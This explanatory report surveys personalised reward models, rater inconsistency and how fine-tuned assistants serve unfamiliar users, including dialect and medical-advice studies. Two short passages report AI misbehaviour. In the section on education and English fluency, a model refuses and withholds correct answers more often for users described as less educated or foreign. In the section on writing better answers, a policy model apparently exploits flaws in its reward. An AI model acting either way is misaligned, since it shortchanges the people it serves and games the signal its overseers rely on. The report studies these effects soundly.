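A reward model can learn only from raters' choices among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Religious and non-religious raters may choose the same response if every option is secular, and their agreement is then weak evidence of what they want.

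This seems to be common. The values expressed in English responses from the 21 models the team tested covered only 41% of participants. When a model wrote four independent responses to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts on average. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. High agreement between staff and customers would therefore be more convincing if the retailer had first made sure the responses differed in ways either group might care about.

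### Real disagreement or noise?

There are two traditions for dealing with raters who disagree, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains. One assumes a single right answer and treats disagreement as error to average out. The other treats disagreement as a reproducible sign that people see things differently. The votes alone can't tell these apart. Suppose again that 60% of votes favour reply A:

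| | Everyone picks A with probability 60% | 60% of people always pick A, 40% always pick B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| A person repeats their earlier choice | 52% | 100% |
| Best success rate if the model knows each person | 60% | 100% |

In the first case nobody has a distinctive preference for a model to learn. In the second, personal information would remove all of the disappointment. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases. If q is a person's probability of choosing A, and repeated choices are independent, then

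agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 · variance of q between people

People are not very consistent in their judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". If everyone had the same taste but followed it only 80% of the time, they would agree with each other 68% of the time, as often as with themselves. People could therefore disagree often without differing in taste, although ten participants are too few for a precise estimate.

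Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar inconsistency in PRISM. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 19.9% had ratings at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The greeting offers little basis for a preference, but the neutral answer could seem balanced or evasive, so the second participant's rating may have depended on which quality they noticed.

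Repeating the question doesn't catch every problem. People may remember their first choice, which makes them look more consistent than they are. They may also interpret the question differently. If one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, clearer instructions could remove the disagreement without a personalised model. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend also rewording the question, swapping the order of the responses and checking whether a person's choices are consistent across related prompts. To detect different interpretations, researchers can interview raters or test whether the same question works differently in different groups.

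*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked mouse movements as people read responses and found that re-reading was associated with more agreement, while longer reading paths that looped back were associated with less. These associations may not be causal, since a difficult pair of responses could cause both the looping and the disagreement.

Noise doesn't always cancel out when developers average many ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference in scores may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could also remove people who sincerely hold more permissive views.

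The same reasoning can distinguish differences between groups from disagreement within them. Suppose staff and customers judge the same pairs. If members of each group agree with one another much more than with the other group, a model trained on customers' comparisons should serve customers better. If customers disagree with one another as much as with staff, but each customer chooses consistently when asked again, changing the group that supplies the data will achieve little.

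## Can a personalised model adapt to someone it has never seen?

A personalised model can adapt to a new person if that person first makes a few choices for it to learn from, and if their tastes resemble those of people in the training data. In a test on PRISM participants, new people got the full benefit of personalisation after about four choices each. There is much less evidence that a model can adapt from someone's history alone, or that predicting their choices more accurately leads to answers they prefer.

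How far the retailer's assistant can adapt depends on what it knows about the customer:

| What the assistant has | Example | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A first-time visitor asks about a late parcel | Treat the visitor as a typical customer |
| A history, but no judgements of responses | A returning customer has sent emails before | Guess preferences from the emails |
| A few judgements | A customer has chosen between five pairs of replies | Fit the model to those choices (few-shot adaptation) |

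Personalisation can't help a first-time visitor if the assistant has no information about them, so the rest of the evidence concerns people for whom it has at least some.

### Three ways to represent a person

A handful of choices is far too few to train a separate reward model for each new person, so the main methods learn most of the model from many people's comparisons and fill in only a short description of each person.

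Variational preference learning (VPL) uses an encoder, a network that turns a person's comparisons into a list of numbers called a code. The reward model takes this code as input along with each response. To adapt to someone new, VPL passes their comparisons through the encoder without retraining anything.

Pluralistic alignment (PAL) places people and responses in the same mathematical space. Each person has an ideal point, and responses closer to it count as better. PAL builds each ideal point by mixing a few learned prototypes, so adapting to someone new means finding their mixture.

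*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several shared reward functions and weights them separately for each person. Barreto and colleagues arrived at the same structure, as did Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), who call it PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. One version of PAL is a special case of LoRe's formula.

### How LoRe works

LoRe calculates person i's reward for response y to request x as

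p_i(x, y) = w_iᵀR(x, y) = Σ w_ib · R_b(x, y), summed over b

Here R(x, y) is a list of B scores, one from each shared function, and w_i holds the person's weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. The method has three steps:

1. An existing reward model, which stays frozen, converts each request and response into 4,096 numbers. LoRe multiplies these by a table of adjustable values to get the B scores.
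2. Training adjusts the table and the weights of all the seen users together, to make their actual choices as probable as possible. Nobody specifies what the shared functions should measure.
3. For a new person, LoRe freezes the table and fits only that person's weights to their choices.

As in an ordinary reward model, the difference between two rewards gives the log odds of the person's choice. Suppose the retailer's model has two shared functions that happen to measure brevity and sympathy. A brief reply scores 3 for brevity and 1 for sympathy, and a sympathetic reply scores 1 and 3. For an employee with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, which gives a 77% chance of picking the brief reply.

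A new customer compares four such pairs and picks the sympathetic reply three times. The best-fitting weights are about 0.23 and 0.77, which give a 75% chance that the customer will pick the sympathetic reply next time. If the customer had picked it all four times, the weights would be 0 and 1, and the prediction would be only 88%. The limits on the weights keep the prediction from becoming too extreme on so little evidence.

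The shared functions also limit which preferences the model can represent. If this customer cares mainly about getting a phone number, and no shared function measures that, no set of weights will capture the preference. More choices from the customer would not help, because the retailer would have to retrain the shared functions on people who care about phone numbers.

### The PRISM test

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the PRISM participants who had held at least six conversations. They divided them at random into 643 seen and 643 unseen users and set aside about half of each person's data for testing. This left an average of 3.84 comparisons per seen user for training and 3.87 per unseen user for adaptation. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which response a person preferred, averaged over 20 repeats. Gains are measured from the reference, which is the existing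 reward model without further training.

| Model | Seen users (%) | Unseen users (%) | Gain, seen (points) | Gain, unseen (points) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 58.8 | 57.3 | – | – | – |
| One shared model | 64.0 | 61.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 71% |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 16% |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 14% |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 112% |

The reference model did not train on either group, so its 1.5-point drop suggests that the unseen users' choices were slightly harder to predict.

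PAL and LoRe did equally well on seen users. On unseen users, PAL lost nearly all of its advantage and did worse than the shared model, while LoRe kept all of its advantage. A retailer that tested PAL only on staff who had supplied training data would have greatly overestimated how well it would work for anyone else.

LoRe's equal scores for seen and unseen users are not very surprising. Both groups supplied the same amount of data, and each seen user contributed less than 0.2% of the data used to train the shared functions. Being in the seen group should therefore matter very little, as long as LoRe can fit a person's weights as well after training as during it.

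PAL's drop is harder to explain. PAL predicted new choices by seen users well from about four comparisons each, so comparisons from that many people evidently contained enough information. The problem may be how PAL adapts to new people. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's and PAL's descriptions of new people hardly changed as more of those people's choices became available, while LoRe's accuracy kept rising. One could check this by discarding the seen users' descriptions, freezing the rest of PAL and fitting the descriptions again from the same comparisons. If accuracy for seen users then fell to about 59%, the adaptation procedure would be at fault.

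Model size may also have contributed. The VPL model in this test had about 2.4 million adjustable values and PAL had more, whereas LoRe with ten shared functions would have about 47,000. With only around 2,500 training comparisons, a larger model has more opportunity to learn patterns that hold only for the people it trained on.

Bose and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, mostly with the settings from the original code, which may not suit such a small dataset. Their other tests show much smaller gaps. One used comparisons of Reddit post summaries made by 40 paid workers, 20 seen and 20 unseen. Each unseen worker supplied 50 comparisons for adaptation, and no trained model scored more than 1.5 points lower on unseen workers than on seen ones.

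LoRe's lead on the unseen workers also shrank with more training data. With 100 comparisons per seen worker, it scored 66.2% and the shared model 60.0%. With 150, the scores were 66.7% and 64.3%. A shared model may therefore close much of the gap when people judge something as uniform as a summary.

PRISM's unseen users were chosen at random, so they again correspond to the employee who joined late. To test the customers' case more closely, researchers could learn the shared functions from participants in some countries or age groups and fit weights for people in others.

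### How the number of answers matters

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL after 5, 10 and 20 answers from each new user. They gave each method the same number of attempts at finding good settings. A language model simulated the users, each of whom had two traits, such as liking concise answers.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
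| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper describes these figures in one place as accuracy at ranking responses and in another as win rates over unpersonalised responses, so they are best used only to compare the methods. VPL matched PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten, which fits the finding that its codes change little with extra data. VPL did far better than PAL here, unlike in the PRISM test, so their relative performance evidently depends on the data and settings. LoRe was not part of this comparison.

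PReF also chooses which replies to ask a customer to compare, since a pair that differs only in sympathy reveals nothing about their taste for brevity. After each answer, it selects the pair for which its prediction of the customer's choice is most uncertain, given their answers so far. With 15 questions chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones. More of the retailer's customers would probably answer 15 questions than 40, though many would not answer even five.

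The shared functions have to be learned from data that identify the rater. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without rater identities, and refitted only its final layer to ten choices from each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original. Their own model, which had learned shared functions from identified raters, predicted about 70% of the new users' choices correctly.

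They also put the ten choices in a prompt and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to predict the next one. Neither did better than chance, so a capable assistant won't necessarily work out what someone likes from a few examples. The test used 2024 models and simulated users with odd tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, so it doesn't rule out adapting a current model by prompting.

### New people with familiar tastes

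Most simulated tests make adaptation easier than it would be with the retailer's customers. Barreto and colleagues built users from 13 likes and dislikes, and PReF's users each had two traits from a list of seven opposing pairs. In both cases, a new user could be a new combination of tastes that the training users already had.

LoRe's simulated test used the PersonalLLM dataset, in which each user's preferences are a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, the same structure LoRe assumes. With 45 comparisons from each seen user and nine from each unseen one, LoRe scored 93% to 96% on unseen users, against 86% to 93% for the shared model. VPL had a large gap in one setting, scoring 93.9% on seen users and 84.1% on unseen ones. The shared model scored 87.2% on the same unseen users, so personalising with VPL made predictions for new people worse.

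Barreto and colleagues ran a harder test, in which existing reward models stood in for users. They trained their personalised model on all but one of these reward models, then adapted it to the one left out using 50 comparisons. Nothing in the design guaranteed that the new "user" would be a mixture of known tastes. In most cases the personalised model matched or beat both the shared model and the one with a refitted final layer. The reward models had all learned from human preferences and often agreed, so the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. The results therefore probably overstate the benefit for everyday requests.

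### When the new person has made no choices

A returning customer's old emails may suggest what the customer wants, but they don't contain judgements of the assistant's replies. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models can choose between responses for someone who has left this kind of history but no judgements. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wants from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those requirements and one that avoided meeting them.

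The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. Its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it was given the user's requirements, so the choices were easy with that information.

The main test gave the models no information about the user, so the 76% figure measures how often general good sense leads to the right choice, not the limit of personalisation. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which many people would find useful. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general. Human raters gave them between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, while the preferred responses scored about 4.9 or higher.

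Ma and colleagues then tested whether a profile describing the user helped. They adapted VPL and PAL to use this profile instead of past choices, and trained them on a separate set of comparisons. The table gives simple averages over the three subject areas, in per cent.

| Base model | Method | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shared model | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VPL | 64.2 | 66.6 |
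| Llama 3.1 8B | PAL | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Shared model | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 |

Profiles helped all three methods on the larger base model but only VPL on the smaller one. The shared model without a profile scored highest, although the paper's description suggests that it may have received some background about the user. Changing the base model often affected scores more than adding a profile did.

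These results don't contradict LoRe's, because the adapted methods had none of the new person's choices to learn from. They suggest that the retailer shouldn't expect a method designed for few-shot adaptation to work equally well on old emails.

Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's raw history to the prompts of existing reward models lowered their accuracy. They then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely requirements for the current question. Giving the reward models this list recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original, though they remained far less accurate than when given the true requirements.

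### A phone assistant and three new users

In *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation on how people use their phones. Over about a month, 95 people in mainland China recorded what they wanted to do and the steps they took. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B to guess what a person wanted to do next and, separately, to carry out an instruction in that person's usual way.

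To test the models on new people, the team removed three users from the training data and kept 126 of their recordings for testing. The success rate for guesses was 19.9% on the ordinary test set and 15.1% for the three new users. The success rate for carrying out instructions was 13.5% on the ordinary test set and 13.2% for the new users.

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 3.1% and 1.5% on the full test sets. If those scores also held for the three new users, the fine-tuned model kept about 71% of its gain in guessing and 98% of its gain in carrying out instructions. But the base model's scores for these three people are missing, and these people may have been unusually easy or hard to predict. The drop in guessing is about six recordings out of 126. No whole number of successes out of 126 gives 13.2%, so the test of carrying out instructions probably used fewer recordings. With only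 three people, either result could change considerably if different people were chosen.

As in *LongLaMP*, the model could still read the unseen users' histories at test time. It had up to 20 earlier tasks when guessing the next one, and a record of a similar task when carrying out an instruction. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 guessed correctly 9.9% of the time with three screenshots and 20 earlier tasks, and 4.3% with the screenshots alone. Much of the apparent ability to serve a new user may therefore depend on that user's history.

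### When a separate model for each person does worse

Personalisation may not help even when there is a lot of personal data. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a language model write up to 30 candidate texts for a user, and a reward model choose the one closest to what that user would have written. They compared a global reward model, trained on everyone's data, with a separate model for each person. They measured success by how closely the wording of the chosen text matched what the user had actually written.

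On product reviews, the separate models predicted quality slightly better than the global model on average but chose worse reviews. The separate model collapsed for 25% of the 20 test users, or about five people. Zhang and He define collapse as a correlation below 0.1 between a model's scores and the true quality. The global model did not collapse for any user.

Their approximate formula for the quality of the chosen text shows why this matters:

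U(N) ≈ μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here μ is the average quality of the candidates, σ is how much their quality varies, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality, N is the number of candidates, and c is a constant. Generating more candidates does not improve the result if ρ is zero, and makes it worse if ρ is negative, because the reward model then tends to score worse candidates higher.

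Collapse was most common among people whose candidates were all of similar quality. A model can then keep its training error low by giving every candidate nearly the same score. To prevent this, Zhang and He had the model predict both a score and the score's uncertainty, so that noisy examples influence training less. Averaged over five writing tasks, the share of collapsed users fell from 15% to zero. The share of requests with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%.

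The people in this study had the longest histories in their datasets, and each person's model was trained on 80% of that person's data, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work for new users. But if training a separate model for each person can fail even with a long history, it is unlikely to work for a new user who has answered five questions. Methods such as LoRe avoid some of this risk because they fit only a few numbers per person.

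### From predicting choices to writing better answers

Nearly all of these tests measure whether a reward model can pick the response someone prefers from a given pair. A customer benefits only if the assistant then writes better replies. Ma and colleagues measured both for six reward models, using a small Qwen model to write the answers. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses in one test and supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning in the other. A larger language model judged how well the final answers met each user's requirements, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the reward models, all from the InternLM2 family, gave these average results:

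| Reward model | Correct choices on the benchmark | Answer quality, best of 16 | Answer quality after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The smallest reward model was barely better than guessing on the benchmark but led to answers almost as good as those from the most accurate one. The largest reward model picked the correct answer much more often than the smallest, yet training with it made the answers worse than before. The team used no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have let the small Qwen model exploit mistakes in the reward.

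Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts the quality of the final answers well. It predicted quality better than two earlier benchmarks, but its rank correlation with quality was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

A small PReF experiment provides the most direct evidence that adaptation can improve answers for real people. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the shared functions entirely from simulated users, then recruited 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which PReF used to estimate their weights. In another 15 comparisons, they chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version personalised for them. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

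That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 judgements were independent, so personalisation probably suited some volunteers much better than others. The comparison also can't separate personalisation from general improvement. If most people like slightly shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, shortening every answer would often win without any information about the individual. Showing each volunteer answers personalised for someone else would separate the two. If those answers also won about 67% of the time, the retailer could change the assistant's style for everyone without asking customers any questions.

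PReF did better still on PRISM, where its answers beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Answers based on instructions the participants had written themselves won 61.9% of the time. But a language model simulating the participants both supplied the training preferences and judged the answers. PReF may therefore have learned the simulated preferences, which might differ from the participants' own.

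## What happens when unfamiliar people use deployed assistants?

People often get much less from an assistant than tests of the model alone suggest. Some groups get worse results than others, although the differences vary between models and are sometimes too small to detect. Few studies of real users vary the fine-tuning data, so it is usually unclear whether fine-tuning causes these gaps.

### A medical trial with members of the public

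Bean, Payne and colleagues tested chatbots as a source of medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. The researchers asked each participant to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios that doctors had written, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each group supplied 600 responses.

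| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the chatbots didn't improve people's decisions in these scenarios. But the participants weren't really ill, and they used the models in 2024. Today's models are far more capable, so the size of the loss may be out of date.

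In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants included one in their own answers at least 34 points less often than the models mentioned one in conversation. More than half of the total drop therefore happened after the models had mentioned a relevant condition.

The earlier loss arose partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those they mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

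The later loss happened because people couldn't tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

An incomplete message is a kind of input shift. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks start from cases already in clinical form, while patients bring vague or misframed worries. Bean and colleagues found that, for the same reason, exam questions poorly predicted how well people would do with a model's help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

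A test that scores only the model's replies would also miss the later loss. The retailer's assistant might list three reasons for a late parcel, including the right one, and the customer might still act on a wrong one. Fine-tuning could plausibly affect both losses, since it influences whether a model asks follow-up questions and how many possibilities it offers. The trial can't show whether it does, because it didn't compare fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

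### Education and fluency in English

An assistant may also treat people differently because of information it has about them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this without real users, by placing short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions.

The 2024 model Claude Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when it had no biography of the user. It scored 91.7% when the biography described an American with little education and 69.3% when it described an Iranian with little education. GPT-4's score changed by less than a percentage point with the same biographies. Averaged over both kinds of question, Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the time for foreign users with little education and 3.6% of the time without a biography.

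Claude could answer most of these questions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its drop. But some of the biographies were close to caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a question. The experiment shows that a model can withhold knowledge because of how a prompt describes someone, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

How people write is a more common clue. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate writing requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese into English at different levels of proficiency. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. An improvement of one level (out of four) in a single aspect of proficiency, such as vocabulary or spelling, was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality on a five-point scale. A model ten times larger scored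 about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is linear, moving from the lowest to the highest level in the aspect with the largest effect would help about as much as making the model 100 times larger.

The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised answers. Some of the loss may have little to do with English, because one of the two most important aspects was how fully the writer developed their ideas, and a native speaker who writes a vague request would have the same problem. The requests were also imitations of learners' English, and the language model's ratings of the answers correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.55).

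*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that more people in Asia and Africa wrote to a chatbot mainly in English than estimates of English ability in their countries would suggest. Early adopters may know more English than their compatriots, but many were probably writing in a second language.

### Dialect and country

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions in standard English and in other dialects. On general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points in dialects such as Singaporean and African American English. These drops overstate the effect, because a model's score on questions it got right can only go down. Accuracy also fell on the full set of questions, but by less.

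The most relevant study for the retailer is *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), in which real people asked a GPT-4o agent to change or return orders. Its US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English, with about 40 people in each age group except the oldest African American English group, which had 22. Each person attempted four tasks, and the table gives the percentage that succeeded.

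| Age | Standard American English | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 18.7 points |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.2 points |

After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times higher for speakers of Standard American English. Dialect may not fully explain this large difference, because the groups also differed by race and the comparison doesn't isolate how people worded their messages.

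The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American English and 25.2% for the other users. It may have misunderstood them more often, or they may have departed more often from the task instructions. The researchers read 45 failed conversations from across the study and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone and about 24% to the agent alone. Customers with real orders have no task instructions to depart from, so some of these failures might not happen in ordinary use.

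Results for people in other countries were more encouraging. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, with no statistically significant differences between countries. However, 40 people doing four tasks each produce only 160 conversations, so a true difference of several points could easily go undetected.

### Did fine-tuning cause the differences?

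Finding out requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, using transcripts of a game in which people from the United States, Nigeria and India gave each other hints about a secret word. The model had to guess the word. The base model, Mistral 7B, guessed correctly about 8% of the time for each group. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of the model gained from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

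| Fine-tuned model | United States | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Fine-tuning helped everyone, but some groups gained less than others. If we treat American English as the familiar case, Nigerian speakers saw 69% to 77% of the gain that American speakers did, and Indian speakers saw 52% to 56%. Further training on preferences changed the scores much less than fine-tuning did.

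Fine-tuning may have exposed an existing gap instead of creating one. A base model that can barely play the game will do badly in every dialect, even if it understands one better. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found unequal treatment as early as pretraining, where the standard and dialect versions of the same text pushed a model's weights in more different directions than two unrelated texts in standard English did. To test whether the gap existed before fine-tuning, one could fine-tune Mistral on some of the Indian transcripts. If its accuracy on the remaining ones stayed well below its accuracy for Americans, the cause would probably lie in pretraining or in the conversations themselves.

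Ryan and colleagues also found good results for people who write in other languages. On a reading test in nine languages, fine-tuned chat models improved significantly in most and got significantly worse in none, though their developers had mainly aimed at English. Accidental language variety in the training data may have helped, as about 13% of Tülu 2's SFT data was not in English. Zephyr, whose SFT data was 99.9% English, did worse than its base model in six of the nine languages on a second test. These models also differ in other ways, so the language mix may not be the only reason.

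Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, went further by changing the fine-tuning data. They measured how far a model's replies take on the features of the user's dialect, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. OLMo 2 7B's score for British spelling fell from 0.17 before fine-tuning to 0.06 after direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its score for African American English started at only 0.02 and fell to almost zero.

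The model could still write African American English when a prompt explicitly asked for it, using the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, found a similar contrast in a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Using 100 excerpts from real conversations, they found that it was the best of the models at recognising the dialect's features but used them least when continuing a conversation.

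Kou and colleagues then repeated DPO on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, each time starting from the same SFT model. Adding 20,000 preference pairs that favoured replies in African American English or Singlish had no detectable effect on dialect features missing from those pairs. Adding 60,000, a third of the data, raised the measure by 0.04 on average, but the model also began to use dialect with people who wrote in standard English. A more balanced set, which also penalised using too much dialect or using it with the wrong people, raised the measure by 0.17 without that side effect. On Qwen3 8B, the balanced set raised it by only 0.02.

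Because only the preference data changed, this experiment isolates one part of fine-tuning. But it measures the style of replies to artificially converted requests, not whether the replies were correct. It also does not show whether speakers of a dialect want an assistant to imitate it.

Correct answers seem to depend more on earlier training than on preference training. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three models on text from 18 varieties of English before fine-tuning them. After SFT, Qwen3 8B's score on a set of language tasks in African American English had risen from 56.1 to 65.6, while its score on the standard English version had fallen from 68.4 to 64.0. Preference training then changed how replies sounded but moved these scores by less than a point. Preference training can still introduce problems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025)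 found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American English than on the standard English of white Americans.

### Simulated users and real ones

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model play the user. Three research teams compared these simulated users with real people on the same tasks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested the most simulators, comparing 31 of them with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with real people.

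| Task | Success with simulated users | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a medical condition (Bean and colleagues) | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Choosing a course of action (Bean and colleagues) | 57.3% | under 44.2% |
| Airline and retail service (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | up to 77.8% | 63.6% |
| Retail service (Seshadri and colleagues) | 50% | 45.2% (United States) |

The 50% in the last row reflects the choice of tasks, because Seshadri and colleagues picked three at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%.

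Simulated users make an agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were brief, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to volunteer details such as order numbers. They therefore seldom reproduce the incomplete messages that caused trouble in the medical trial.

Simulated users are also a poor guide to where people will struggle. In the medical trial, simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a scenario had no relationship to real people's success. In the retail study, people succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where the simulated user had failed all five attempts, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of this mismatch is chance, because a simulated user with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Changing the model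 that played the customer also raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, as much as a real improvement to the agent might raise it.

Both customer-service studies scored tasks automatically, counting a task as successful only if the agent left the database in exactly the expected state. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked their participants for their own verdicts, people considered 71% of the tasks scored as failures successful, and 33% of those scored as successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. The gap between dialects was measured with the same kind of scoring, so it may not match the gap in how well people felt the agent had served them.

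Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings. In a small test, it made some of the simulator's habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 71 to 65 out of 100. The retailer could still use simulated customers to compare two versions of its assistant cheaply, if a smaller test with real customers ranked the versions the same way. But a single simulated customer produces only one success rate, which would hide differences between groups, such as the assistant working for half of one group's requests and a third of another's.

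## How should a team test and release a fine-tuned assistant for unfamiliar users?

A team should test the assistant separately on each group of people it will serve, release it to a few people from each group first, and keep the previous version ready to restore. An average over all users can hide a group that gets poor answers, and many people who get poor answers never complain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have published accounts of problems that their checks missed or that appeared only in live use.

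### Describing the training data and the users

The retailer should start by recording who wrote the requests in its fine-tuning data, who wrote or judged the responses, and which kinds of instruction they cover. A simple head count can mislead. Suppose one of its 50 employees wrote half of the requests and the other 49 shared the rest equally. If sᵢ is person i's share of the data, then

effective number of people = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

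This comes to 3.9, so the data are about as concentrated as if four people had contributed equally.

The record should also list which users are missing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, does this for about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI used to test new models. The sample excludes conversations with attached files and all conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

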